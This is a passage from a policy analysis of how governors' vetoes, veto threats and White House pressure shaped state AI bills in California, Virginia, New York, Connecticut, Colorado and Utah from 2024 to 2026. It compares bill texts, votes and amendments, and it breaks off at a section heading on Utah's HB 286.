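He may also have changed his mind on the merits. An observer can't easily tell whether a sponsor has come to prefer disclosure or has concluded that disclosure is all he can get. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) suggest the second, because they state that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." Legislators who wrote that probably saw the bill as a first step.

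Industry lobbying explains the September cuts better than it explains the earlier ones. The committee wrote that the amendments were meant "to address opposition concerns". The amendments removed the audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, took contractors out of the whistleblower protections, and replaced the attorney general's power to change who the law covers with yearly advice from the state's technology department. They also barred cities and counties from passing their own rules on frontier models.

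However, companies and trade groups did not get everything they wanted. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations and for the bill to focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. The Legislature had just moved further from their request on size. The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, so the letter may overstate how much opposition remained.

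The industry was also divided. Anthropic, a frontier developer that SB 53 would regulate, supported the bill and wrote that it avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year. A governor who worries about driving companies away can more easily sign a bill that one of them has endorsed. Anthropic also pointed out that many frontier developers already followed similar practices. Those developers could therefore accept the bill easily, and the law may have changed their behaviour less than its list of duties suggests.

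The veto probably strengthened industry lobbying. Business groups had opposed SB 1047, but the Legislature passed it with audits and large penalties intact. When Newsom rejected it, CalChamber thanked him and said the bill would have stifled innovation. By 2025 legislators knew that he might act on such complaints, so these groups' arguments carried more weight. Newsom's staff also worked directly on SB 53. In the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". Neither man said which changes the governor's office had requested, so some of the cuts credited to the opposition may have been Newsom's.

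The working group's influence is clearest in the provisions Wiener added to SB 53. The published frameworks, the reports on each model, and the mix of mandatory and voluntary incident reporting all closely follow its recommendations. But legislators removed audits despite the report's emphasis on independent evaluation, and they set a threshold based on company revenue against its advice. The report therefore doesn't explain the weaker parts of SB 53.

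The report may have mattered as much for its politics as for its substance. Newsom had rejected SB 1047 for lacking a basis in evidence, and the report he commissioned provided that basis. He could sign SB 53 as the result of his own process without admitting that the veto had been a mistake. The group's leaders helped by stating in his announcement that the law moved the state towards their principles. Newsom created the group when he issued the veto, so some of its influence on the bill is his.

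On balance, the veto best explains the overall move from safety standards to disclosure, and lobbying best explains the final round of cuts. The report explains much of the form of the disclosure duties. This judgement covers only one pair of bills, and a full record of the talks between Wiener and the governor's office could easily change it.

The votes are at least consistent with a real concession. SB 53 won 11 more votes in the Assembly than SB 1047 had, enough to override a veto if one had come. It won one fewer in the Senate. Some members had changed in an election between the two bills, so the softer text may not explain all of the extra support in the Assembly.

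### What Newsom accepted in 2026

California took up audits again a year later, in voluntary form. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which lets independent organisations assess AI systems under standards that a state agency oversees. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the law carries out one of the working group's main recommendations. CIO Dive reported that Newsom also signed AB 1405 that day, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity.

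Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. They show that Newsom was willing to support auditing as a profession, but not that he would have signed a requirement to use it. Of Wiener's two bills, only SB 1047 had an audit requirement when it reached Newsom, so it is unknown whether he would have accepted the requirement in an earlier version of SB 53, which would have started much later, in 2030. Illinois's audit requirement went further than anything Newsom signed.

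Newsom was also not solely responsible for the delay. FastDemocracy's record of AB 1405 shows that a Senate committee held the bill back in August 2025, before it could reach him. Concern about AI had also grown by the time he signed. McNerney cited new evidence that week of threats from the most powerful systems, and Newsom said the technology's potential consequences demanded "sustained action from every level of government", as quoted in MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). Two voluntary measures are only slight evidence that he had become willing to sign stricter bills.

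### Virginia's HB 2094

Virginia's vetoed bill, HB 2094, covered high-risk uses of AI. Companies would have had to assess risks, take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and let people appeal adverse decisions. Only the attorney general could have enforced it. The legislature passed the bill in February 2025, and the duties would have begun in July 2026, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2094*.

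Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025. In *Governor's Veto*, he called it a "burdensome artificial intelligence regulatory framework" and cited his efforts to attract startups and an executive order on the state's own use of AI. He was particularly concerned about smaller companies, according to Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting "algorithmic discrimination"* (2025), although observers considered the bill friendlier to business than Colorado's AI Act.

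An override was never realistic because it required a two-thirds vote in both chambers (Frankfurt Kurnit, *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Bill*), and the bill had only narrowly passed each one (Baker Botts, *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill*).

HB 2094 also had critics among both business and privacy advocates. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) urged Youngkin to veto it on the day it passed the Senate, arguing that nobody had properly analysed its effects on small businesses. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) opposed it as too weak, arguing in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) that exemptions and loopholes would have made it almost meaningless. If the sponsor, Delegate Michelle Maldonado, had softened the bill, she might have satisfied some businesses but would have pleased EPIC even less. By contrast, a large coalition of unions,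 safety groups and other organisations supported SB 53.

Maldonado also had less reason than Wiener to bargain with the governor who had vetoed her bill. Virginia governors cannot serve consecutive terms, so Youngkin would leave office in January 2026, whereas Newsom would remain governor throughout California's next legislative session. Maldonado could wait for Youngkin's successor, and waiting looked wise when Democrats won full control of Virginia's government in November 2025.

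Ten days after the election, Maldonado told the law firm Fisher Phillips that she would reintroduce HB 2094 in a form that applied only to health care (*Virginia Lawmaker Reveals Plan to Regulate AI in Healthcare*). She said she narrowed the bill mainly because of federal threats to block state AI laws, not because of the veto. She also said she had worked with chambers of commerce on provisions that seemed too onerous, including audits, which she thought premature because too few people had the skills to do them.

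No version of the bill appears to have become law in 2026, and it is unclear whether Maldonado filed the health care version. VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026) describes her chatbot bill, which the House postponed until 2027, but does not mention a successor to HB 2094. The House also postponed a Senate bill that would have required health insurers to disclose their use of AI in decisions on claims. That bill also concerned health care but was much narrower than HB 2094.

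This result did not require a veto from the new governor, Abigail Spanberger. Delegate Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chaired the House technology committee, required that AI bills not conflict with the state's data protection law, cost the state much money or clash with President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. The order put at risk part of the nearly $1.5 billion in federal broadband funds that Virginia expected. Spanberger's office told VPM News that it was working with the bills' sponsors to take account of the threat to that money.

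Youngkin's veto was not the only obstacle to regulating AI in Virginia, since the bill did not come back under a new governor. Federal pressure was an important part of the reason, but Hayes also considered many of the bills premature and technically unsound. If he would have stopped them anyway, the threat to broadband funding mattered less than it seems.

Virginia did take a small step towards outside checks on AI models. Spanberger signed HB 797 and SB 384, which tell a legislative commission to study independent verification organisations, the kind of body California's SB 813 also covers. Williams Mullen's *General Assembly Hot Topic Bills End 2026 Virginia Legislative Session* gives the commission's deadline as 1 November 2026, early enough for legislators to use the findings in 2027, when they are due to return to the AI bills they postponed.

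## Bills rewritten or stopped under a governor's threat: New York, Connecticut and Colorado

The governors of New York, Connecticut and Colorado raised much the same objections to AI bills as Newsom and Youngkin did, but none of them vetoed one. All three are Democrats whose party controlled the legislature. Kathy Hochul of New York signed a frontier AI bill after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Ned Lamont of Connecticut said he would veto a bill on high-risk uses, and the House never voted on it. Jared Polis of Colorado signed a similar bill and asked legislators to change it before it took effect.

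### How a chapter amendment works

A New York governor who dislikes part of a bill can sign it on condition that the legislature later passes a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that changes the first. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"*, a guide from the government-reform group Reinvent Albany, describes the process. The governor, the leaders of both chambers and the bill's sponsors negotiate in private. Lobbyists and the agency that would run the new programme can press for changes. If the negotiators agree, the governor signs the original bill and issues a memo outlining the changes, sometimes without specifics. The sponsors introduce the chapter amendment in the next session, and most chapter amendments pass between January and March.

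No law requires legislators to keep their side of the agreement, and the original text remains law until the governor signs the second bill. But Reinvent Albany knows of no chapter amendment that either side has blocked. Legislators probably keep their word because they will need the governor's signature on other bills.

Hochul has used the method more than any governor before her. Bragg and Mellins (2024) found in *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* that she had vetoed about one in eight of the bills she received and amended about one in seven, twice the amendment rate of her predecessor, Andrew Cuomo. Sponsors often prefer an amendment to a veto because they can still claim to have passed a law. But Hochul does not always bargain. She twice proposed sweeping changes to the Grieving Families Act, declined to negotiate further, and vetoed the bill when legislators rejected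 them.

Hochul also has some control over when bills reach her. By custom, New York legislators hold a bill they have passed until the governor asks for it, and her office has asked for sensitive bills in December. The regular session ends in June, so a December veto comes when legislators are away from Albany. Bragg and Mellins report that Democrats had veto-proof majorities in three successive sessions but never overrode a veto.

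### The RAISE Act before and after

The RAISE Act, a frontier AI bill by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, passed the Senate 58–1 and the Assembly 119–22 on 12 June 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. Both votes exceeded the 42 senators and 100 Assembly members needed to override a veto, but the sponsors bargained as if they lacked the votes.

Hochul did not receive the bill until December, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). The delay helped her because California had by then enacted SB 53, and she could propose its text, which would soon apply to many of the companies the New York bill covered. If she had needed to act in June, she could have offered legislators only her own redraft or no law at all.

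Governor Hochul's opening offer copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless legislators substituted California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The talks stalled because she treated the proposal as her best offer and the sponsors could not accept it. They settled on California's text with some stricter additions, and she signed the original bill on 19 December. In her approval message, she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She ended the message with "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

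Hochul signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026. Digital Policy Alert lists the original act as in force from 19 March, so for eight days New York technically had a much stricter law than the one she had agreed to.

The table compares the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed in June, with the Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026). The comparison with California draws on Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

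| Feature | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 | Compared with California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models; some models distilled from larger ones | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same |
| Dangerous models | No deployment if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; large developers publish risk assessments | Same |
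| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours; within 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Stricter: California's basic deadline is 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Stricter for repeat violations: California's limit stays at $1 million |
| Supervising office | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to write rules | Stricter: California's agency has no similar power |
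| Ownership statement and fee | None | Large developers file a statement at least every two years and pay towards the office's costs | Stricter: no equivalent in California |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 | One year later |

The ban on deploying dangerous models was the most important loss. The June text also required developers to "implement appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk, which would have let a court judge whether a company's precautions were good enough. Under the amended act, large developers describe their own precautions, and the state can fine those that don't follow them. New York dropped the outside safety standard, as California had after its governor's veto.

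The 72-hour deadline is a limited victory because the amendments also adopted California's narrower definition of an incident. New York will get reports sooner than California, but mostly about the same few events. The June text covered any theft of a model's weights that was clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Under the amended act, as in California, a theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

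The bill also lost some less visible provisions. The June text let the attorney general see a developer's nearly unredacted safety protocol and seek a court order as well as a fine. The amended act gives no such access, and its section on violations provides only for fines against large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about their models and report incidents, but that section sets no penalty for failing to do so.

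The new office may be the sponsors' most valuable gain. It can consider further reporting or publication requirements, including details of what happened after an incident, without going back to the legislature, but it probably could not restore the deployment ban that way. The office is part of a department whose head the governor appoints, so how strict it is will depend partly on the governor.

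The bill lost its independent audits and whistleblower protections before it passed in June, so Governor Hochul's bargaining in December did not remove them. MultiState dates both removals to an earlier amendment, though Cooley's comparison wrongly attributes them to the later ones. Bores explained that the state's labour law already covered most of what the whistleblower section would have done. The sponsors may have dropped the audits with Hochul in mind.

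The link between the governor's opposition and the changes is clearer in New York than in California. New York's legislature had finished its bill, and the text changed because the governor would not sign it otherwise. In California, a year of expert advice and lobbying came between the veto and the final text of SB 53. The New York governor's reasons are less clear. Gounardes accused technology and venture capital firms of trying to write their own safety laws. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, praised her for reducing the "patchwork" of state rules, a goal she could have had without any lobbying.

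Hochul's threat seems to have been closer to an opening position than a commitment. She had called for California's text but accepted a stricter one, with no obvious political damage. The sponsors would have gained nothing by treating her first offer as final. But her concessions were modest compared with what the sponsors gave up, and given her record on the Grieving Families Act, they had good reason to think she might refuse everything.

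### Connecticut's SB 2 in three sessions

Connecticut's SB 2 was mainly a bill on high-risk uses of AI. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024) opens with a definition of "algorithmic discrimination". From July 2025, developers would have had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from such discrimination, according to Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024). Microsoft and IBM supported the bill, while the Consumer Technology Association opposed it.

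Lamont was slow to threaten a veto openly. On 22 April 2024, his office said only that he remained concerned about a "fast moving space" and did not want to "stymie innovation". Two days later, the Senate passed the bill anyway, 24–12 along party lines. Matt Ritter, the Democratic Speaker of the House, had already warned the sponsor, Senator James Maroney, that he was unlikely to call a vote unless the bill addressed the administration's concerns about its first seven sections.

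After the Senate vote, Ritter suggested that he might let the House vote unless the administration explicitly threatened a veto, which it had so far only hinted at. "They're gonna have to say, 'We would veto the bill,'" he told reporters. Connecticut Public explained that Lamont generally disliked making explicit veto threats and that Ritter could spare him from making one by not calling the bill for a vote.

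Lamont then told reporters that he would veto the bill. The decision not to hold a House vote came shortly afterwards, according to *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024), published by CBIA, the state's main business association. On 7 May, the day before the session ended, Maroney confirmed that the House would not take up the bill.

In 2025 supporters removed the most controversial sections, and the Senate passed the bill 32–4, according to News 12 Connecticut's *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*. The remaining bill would have required companies to tell people when AI was making important decisions about them, such as whether they qualified for a mortgage. Lamont again threatened a veto. He worried about a "patchwork quilt" of state rules in which Connecticut's would be "stricter and broader than most", quoted in News 12 Connecticut's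 *Thousands of bills didn't pass this year*. The House again did not vote on the bill. Legislators did pass a ban on deepfake revenge pornography and money for AI education, CT Mirror (2025) reported.

The third attempt, SB 5 in 2026, succeeded. Maroney wrote it with Lamont's office and the attorney general, and the governor endorsed it.

| Year and bill | Senate vote | Governor's position | House vote | Result |
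|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, SB 2 | 24–12 | Veto threat | None | Died |
| 2025, SB 2 | 32–4 | Veto threat | None | Died; small parts enacted separately |
| 2026, SB 5 | 32–4 | Endorsed | 131–17 | Signed 27 May |

The 2026 votes come from Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026), and the signing date comes from The National Law Review's *SB 5* (2026).

SB 5 regulates high-risk uses more narrowly than its predecessors but covers almost everything else more broadly. It omits the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Employers must tell applicants and workers when an automated tool affects decisions about them, and they can't use the tool as a defence against a discrimination complaint. The National Law Review's list of covered areas doesn't include lending or housing. The additions include chatbot safety rules, limits on social media for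 minors, and some provisions on frontier developers that use the same thresholds as California's law.

### Whether the threat stopped the House vote

The best evidence that the threat had an effect in 2024 is Ritter's statement two weeks earlier. He said publicly that a threat from Lamont would keep the bill off the floor. Lamont then made the threat, and the bill stayed off the floor. Legislative leaders rarely reveal so much in advance about how they will respond to a threat.

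The bill might have died anyway. The Associated Press reported in Newsday (2024) that the veto threat "scuttled" it, but also listed other prominent proposals that failed the same night, on subjects from tenants' protections to energy drinks. The session lasted only three months, and Ritter said, "There are just some bills you can't do because of time."

The shortage of time may also have made the threat more effective. In the last days of a session, time the House spends on one bill is unavailable for others, so leaders will naturally first drop a bill they expect the governor to veto, even if they would otherwise have found time for it. A threat made that late also left little room for the compromise that the bargaining models predict, because an amended bill would have had to go back to the Senate.

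A third possibility is that Ritter lacked the votes or the enthusiasm. A Speaker who wants to avoid a difficult vote has good reason to make the governor take the blame, and Ritter's demand for an explicit threat would have helped him do that. The House did not vote on the bill in either year, so its support there is unknown. Maroney's office left this possibility open in Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Trump's Push to Ban State Level AI Regulation* (2025), which says the 2025 bill "did not gain the support needed" and also blames the veto threat.

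The next two sessions make these explanations less likely. Connecticut's sessions are about two months longer in odd years, so lack of time is a weaker explanation for 2025. By then the bill also had substantial Republican support in the Senate. In 2026 the Senate vote was the same as in 2025, but the governor had changed sides, and the House passed the bill by a large majority. The comparison is imperfect because the 2026 bill, SB 5, was different, and its protections for children made it easier to support.

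Events in Colorado at the same time in 2024 suggest the same thing. Its legislature was considering a bill modelled on Connecticut's. Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat* reports that the Colorado House advanced its bill the night Connecticut's died, and it passed the next day. Polis hadn't committed to signing, but Colorado's legislators do not appear to have faced an explicit threat like Lamont's. The two legislatures differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only supporting evidence.

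Judging by the three sessions, Lamont's opposition probably decided whether the House voted. The evidence is stronger for 2025 than for 2024, when his explicit veto threat may have added less than it seems. Ritter was already reluctant to call the bill when Lamont's office had expressed only concern, so much of the governor's influence came before he mentioned a veto.

The threat was also believable. Newsday reported that after the 2024 session Lamont vetoed another bill from his own party, for a $3 million fund that could have helped striking workers. SB 2 got 24 votes in the 36-member Senate that year, exactly the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a single Democrat could have prevented an override.

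Lamont's first threat led Maroney to return with a milder bill, as the models of repeated bargaining predict. His second came after most of the contested sections had already been removed, which suggests that he also objected to Connecticut acting almost alone, an objection that softening the text could not fully answer. WSHU's *CT passes new AI law adding regulations on chatbots, social media* (2026) reports that by 2026 he had concluded that neither Washington nor the social media companies were doing enough. His office had also helped write the new bill, so it is hard to tell how far he and Maroney had each moved towards the other's position.

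### Colorado's signature with reservations

Colorado's SB 24-205 required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Governor Polis signed it on 17 May 2024 "with reservations". The law would not take effect until 1 February 2026, which left two regular sessions for changes. In a letter to legislators, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024), Polis said that industry and others should use that time to "fine tune the provisions" and ensure that the law did not hold back new technology. He also urged legislators to "significantly improve" it, according to the Workforce Bulletin.

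The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents business, said the governor's statement "sounded more like a veto". A week after the signing, a group of trade associations opposed to the bill also used the statement in a joint letter, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), telling him that they appreciated and shared his concerns and that most of their own remained unaddressed.

Legislators could not agree on a revision in the 2025 regular session. That August, in a special session that Polis called, they passed SB 25B-004, which moved the start date to 30 June 2026. Shortly after the 2026 session ended, Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the 2024 law, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez was a sponsor of both laws. The National Law Review describes Colorado's new approach as narrower.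 Because the replacement came before the postponed start date, the original duties apparently never took effect.

### Whether a reservation can act as a delayed veto

In the bargaining model, a governor gives up most of his power by signing a bill. Suppose again that the governor wants regulation at 3 on a scale of strictness, the legislature wants 8, and having no law counts as 0. If he vetoes a bill at 6, the legislature has to offer him something else or accept 0. If he signs it, 6 becomes the new status quo. Legislators can then keep it by doing nothing, and a letter from the governor gives them no reason to move closer to 3.

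The failure to agree in the 2025 regular session fits this prediction. Polis could ask for changes but could not make the legislature pass them, and he waited two years for them. Hochul negotiated her amendments before signing, and they became law about three months later.

In the model, however, a signed law takes effect at once. Opponents of Colorado's law had 20 months to organise before anyone had to comply, and the special session gave them another five. A postponement is also easier to pass than a repeal, because legislators can support it without admitting that the law was a mistake. As long as they keep postponing the start date, nobody has to comply, so opponents get much of what a veto would have given them.

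The approaching date also put pressure on business, because companies that disliked the law would have had to comply with it if the legislature failed to act. This gave the law's supporters bargaining power. Colorado got a narrower law, while Virginia's veto left it without one. A reluctant signature was therefore better for the sponsors than a veto, even though most companies avoided the original duties in both states.

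It is harder to show that Polis's reservations caused the outcome. Trade groups had opposed the bill before he wrote his signing letter, and the US Justice Department later sued over the law. The sponsor may also have found real problems in a statute that was the first of its kind. But Polis announced publicly in his letter, on the day he signed, that he would accept a weaker version, which made it worthwhile to keep lobbying for one. A signature with reservations probably works as a delayed veto only if the law takes effect long after signing and the governor keeps working to change it. Even then, the governor needs a majority in both chambers, which a veto doesn't require.

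### Frontier developers and high-risk uses

The RAISE Act was the only one of these bills aimed mainly at frontier developers. SB 24-205 and both versions of SB 2 mainly concerned high-risk uses, while Connecticut's 2026 law covers both. New York's bill might have survived mostly because of its subject, so it is risky to conclude that bills survive because of chapter amendments and fail because of veto threats.

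Most of the major frontier developers are in California, so a governor elsewhere who signs a frontier AI bill has few local employers to worry about. Bills on high-risk uses of AI can affect many local employers. In Connecticut, Republican Senator John Kissel complained that SB 2 would have the state question every business with 50 or more employees about its software. Governors Lamont and Polis both worried about the effect on their states' technology sectors.

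Hochul also had a compromise to copy in SB 53, which had already passed in a large state with Anthropic's support. Lamont had nothing comparable in 2024, when no state had enacted a broad law on high-risk uses. By 2025 Colorado had enacted one, but its governor had asked for changes before it took effect. If a widely accepted law on high-risk uses had existed, Ritter and Maroney might have been able to offer it to Lamont in place of SB 2.

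## White House opposition to state AI bills

A president cannot veto state legislation, but in 2026 the Trump administration opposed AI bills in two Republican-controlled states, Utah and Florida, and neither bill passed. During the same months, several Democratic-controlled states enacted AI laws, including an Illinois law with stricter duties for frontier developers than California's.

### What a president can do without a veto

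One way the White House can oppose a state AI bill is to appeal to party loyalty. A state legislator from the president's party may want his endorsement or fear that he will support a primary challenger. A call from a White House aide can therefore influence a bill even though the aide has no formal power over it. If officials criticise the bill in public, donors and companies also learn where the president stands.

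Federal agencies can often attach conditions to grants, which can influence states of either party. The Justice Department can also sue a state, arguing that its law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. Lawsuits and funding cuts usually come after a law has passed, but legislators may consider the risk while writing it. A legislator who expects Congress to preempt state AI laws next year also has less reason to fight for one now, even if Congress never acts.

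Unlike a veto, these methods only give a legislature more reasons not to pass a bill, and it can still do so if it wants the bill badly enough.

### The failed moratorium of 2025

The administration first tried to get Congress to preempt state AI laws. For a time, the 2025 tax and spending bill contained a ten-year moratorium on them. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Almost all of the Senate's Republican majority therefore voted against a measure that a Republican administration had promoted, though some may have done so only once they knew it would lose.

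State Republicans had also objected to the moratorium. In Utah, dozens of legislators from both parties signed a letter against it, FOX 13 News Utah reported. The signers included House Speaker Mike Schultz, a Republican, whose chamber later shelved the bill that the White House opposed.

Republicans in Congress tried again in November to pass language that would stop states from enforcing their AI laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). That attempt failed too. About three weeks later, Trump turned to an executive order, which did not require a vote in Congress.

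### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), instructs federal officials and puts no direct duties on states.

| Instruction | Who carries it out | Deadline | Importance for frontier AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws | Attorney general | 30 days | It can sue over any state AI law that the attorney general considers unlawful |
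| Publish a list of "onerous" state laws | Commerce secretary | 90 days | The list must include laws whose disclosure duties may violate the Constitution |
| Deny some broadband money to states with listed laws | Commerce secretary | 90 days | A listed law could cost a state federal funds |
| Consider similar conditions on other discretionary grants | All agencies | None | Conditions could apply to states that have not yet passed a law |
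| Consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard | Federal Communications Commission | 90 days after the list | It could preempt state rules on safety plans and incident reports |
| Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission | 90 days | Little, since it concerns laws that alter a model's "truthful outputs" |
| Draft a federal law that preempts conflicting state laws | White House advisers | None | It could displace most of a frontier AI law |

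The order singled out only one state law, Colorado's AI Act, but the order's language on disclosure applies more naturally to frontier AI laws.

The broadband condition applies only to "non-deployment funds", the part of a state's broadband grant that doesn't pay for building networks, and only as far as federal law allows. The condition on other grants could be more powerful. Agencies were to consider whether a state with a conflicting law could keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while it received the money. Such an agreement would suspend the law without a repeal, a court ruling or a vote in Congress.

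The order's exemption for state child-safety laws is narrower than many people assumed. It applies only to the White House advisers' recommendations to Congress, published in March 2026, which could not propose preempting lawful state protections for children. The exemption does not stop the Justice Department from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one.

### Lawsuits and funding since the order

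The Justice Department created the AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026. Its members came from the department's civil division, the solicitor general's office and the offices of senior officials, and they were to consult David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block Colorado's AI Act on 9 April. Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case, and the court agreed, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by compelling and authorising discrimination on grounds such as race and sex. That argument would be little use against a frontier AI law, which doesn't treat people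 differently by race or sex. In its own complaint, xAI argued that Colorado's disclosure duties were compelled speech. A frontier law might be more vulnerable to that argument, because a developer could say the same about a compulsory safety plan.

Colorado replaced the law on 14 May, before any court had ruled. The rewrite had been under discussion since 2024, so the federal suit may have hurried legislators but was probably not the main cause.

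In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the creation of fake nude images of real people. *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (Raw Story, 2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the federal government's views. In both Colorado and Minnesota, the department supported a company that had already sued. Neither law was mainly about frontier AI. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force would obtain a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

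The Federal Trade Commission acted later than the order required. On 1 July it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Colorado had already repealed the law at the centre of the proposal, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

In October Attorney General Todd Blanche merged the litigation task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, according to Stanciuc's *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (2026). The new body also coordinates cases against criminals and foreign governments that misuse AI. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reported that it took over the old task force's staff and open cases. Challenging state laws is now one of several jobs for the task force, so it may get less attention.

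Funding decisions are harder to track than lawsuits because the order covers every federal agency's discretionary grants. The threat to withhold money can also work without being carried out, as it seems to have done in Virginia.

### Utah's HB 286

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked for Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The bill addressed catastrophic risks and the safety of children who use chatbots.

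The original text of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) defined a catastrophic loss as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Developers would have had to consider whether a model might materially contribute to such a loss in a single incident by helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The text defined a child safety risk as a foreseeable risk that a chatbot would treat a minor in a way that, if a person did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury or severe distress.

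Large developers would have had to publish a safety plan. They would also have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users. According to an AI-generated summary from the Better Utah Institute, an advocacy group whose staff had not reviewed it, developers would also have had to publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a new model and set up anonymous channels for employees' concerns. An employee who suffered retaliation could have sued for reinstatement and double back pay. Fines would have reached $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

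A House committee approved a revised version 8–0 on 27 January, with two members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). The bill then went to the House floor, where Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" it (postpone it while keeping it on the calendar), and the House never voted on it.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 15 February that White House officials had urged Fiefia, in calls over the previous two weeks, not to move the bill forward. They offered no changes that would make it acceptable. A source familiar with the calls said an official had told Fiefia that nothing he did would make the official happy.

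On 12 February the Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which handles the White House's relations with states, wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, to oppose HB 286. The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) makes its whole argument in one 22-word sentence, gives no legal reason and cites no particular section. A statement of administration policy on a bill in Congress normally identifies provisions that legislators could change. By calling HB 286 "unfixable", the White House told Utah's legislators that no amendment would end its opposition.

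The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when asked, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, doubted that security was the real motive, since Sacks had pushed to loosen controls on chip sales to China. Another reason, according to Axios, was that Fiefia's bill resembled California's law, and similar rules in several states could have become a national standard in practice while Congress prepared for another fight over preemption.

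Fiefia answered mildly, describing the memo as a sign of "future partnership and dialogue" and saying AI regulation would remain an issue in Utah. Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, was blunter, saying regulation "should be left to the states". However, he distinguished between developing a model in competition with China and selling sexualised chatbots to children in Utah. His remarks strongly supported the child protection half of HB 286 but gave weaker support to its rules on catastrophic risk.

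An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of breaking a promise to leave child-safety laws alone. The order contained no such general promise, although Sacks had made one, according to the piece. HB 286 also went well beyond child safety, so the White House could oppose it for its duties on catastrophic risk.

### Whether the White House stopped HB 286

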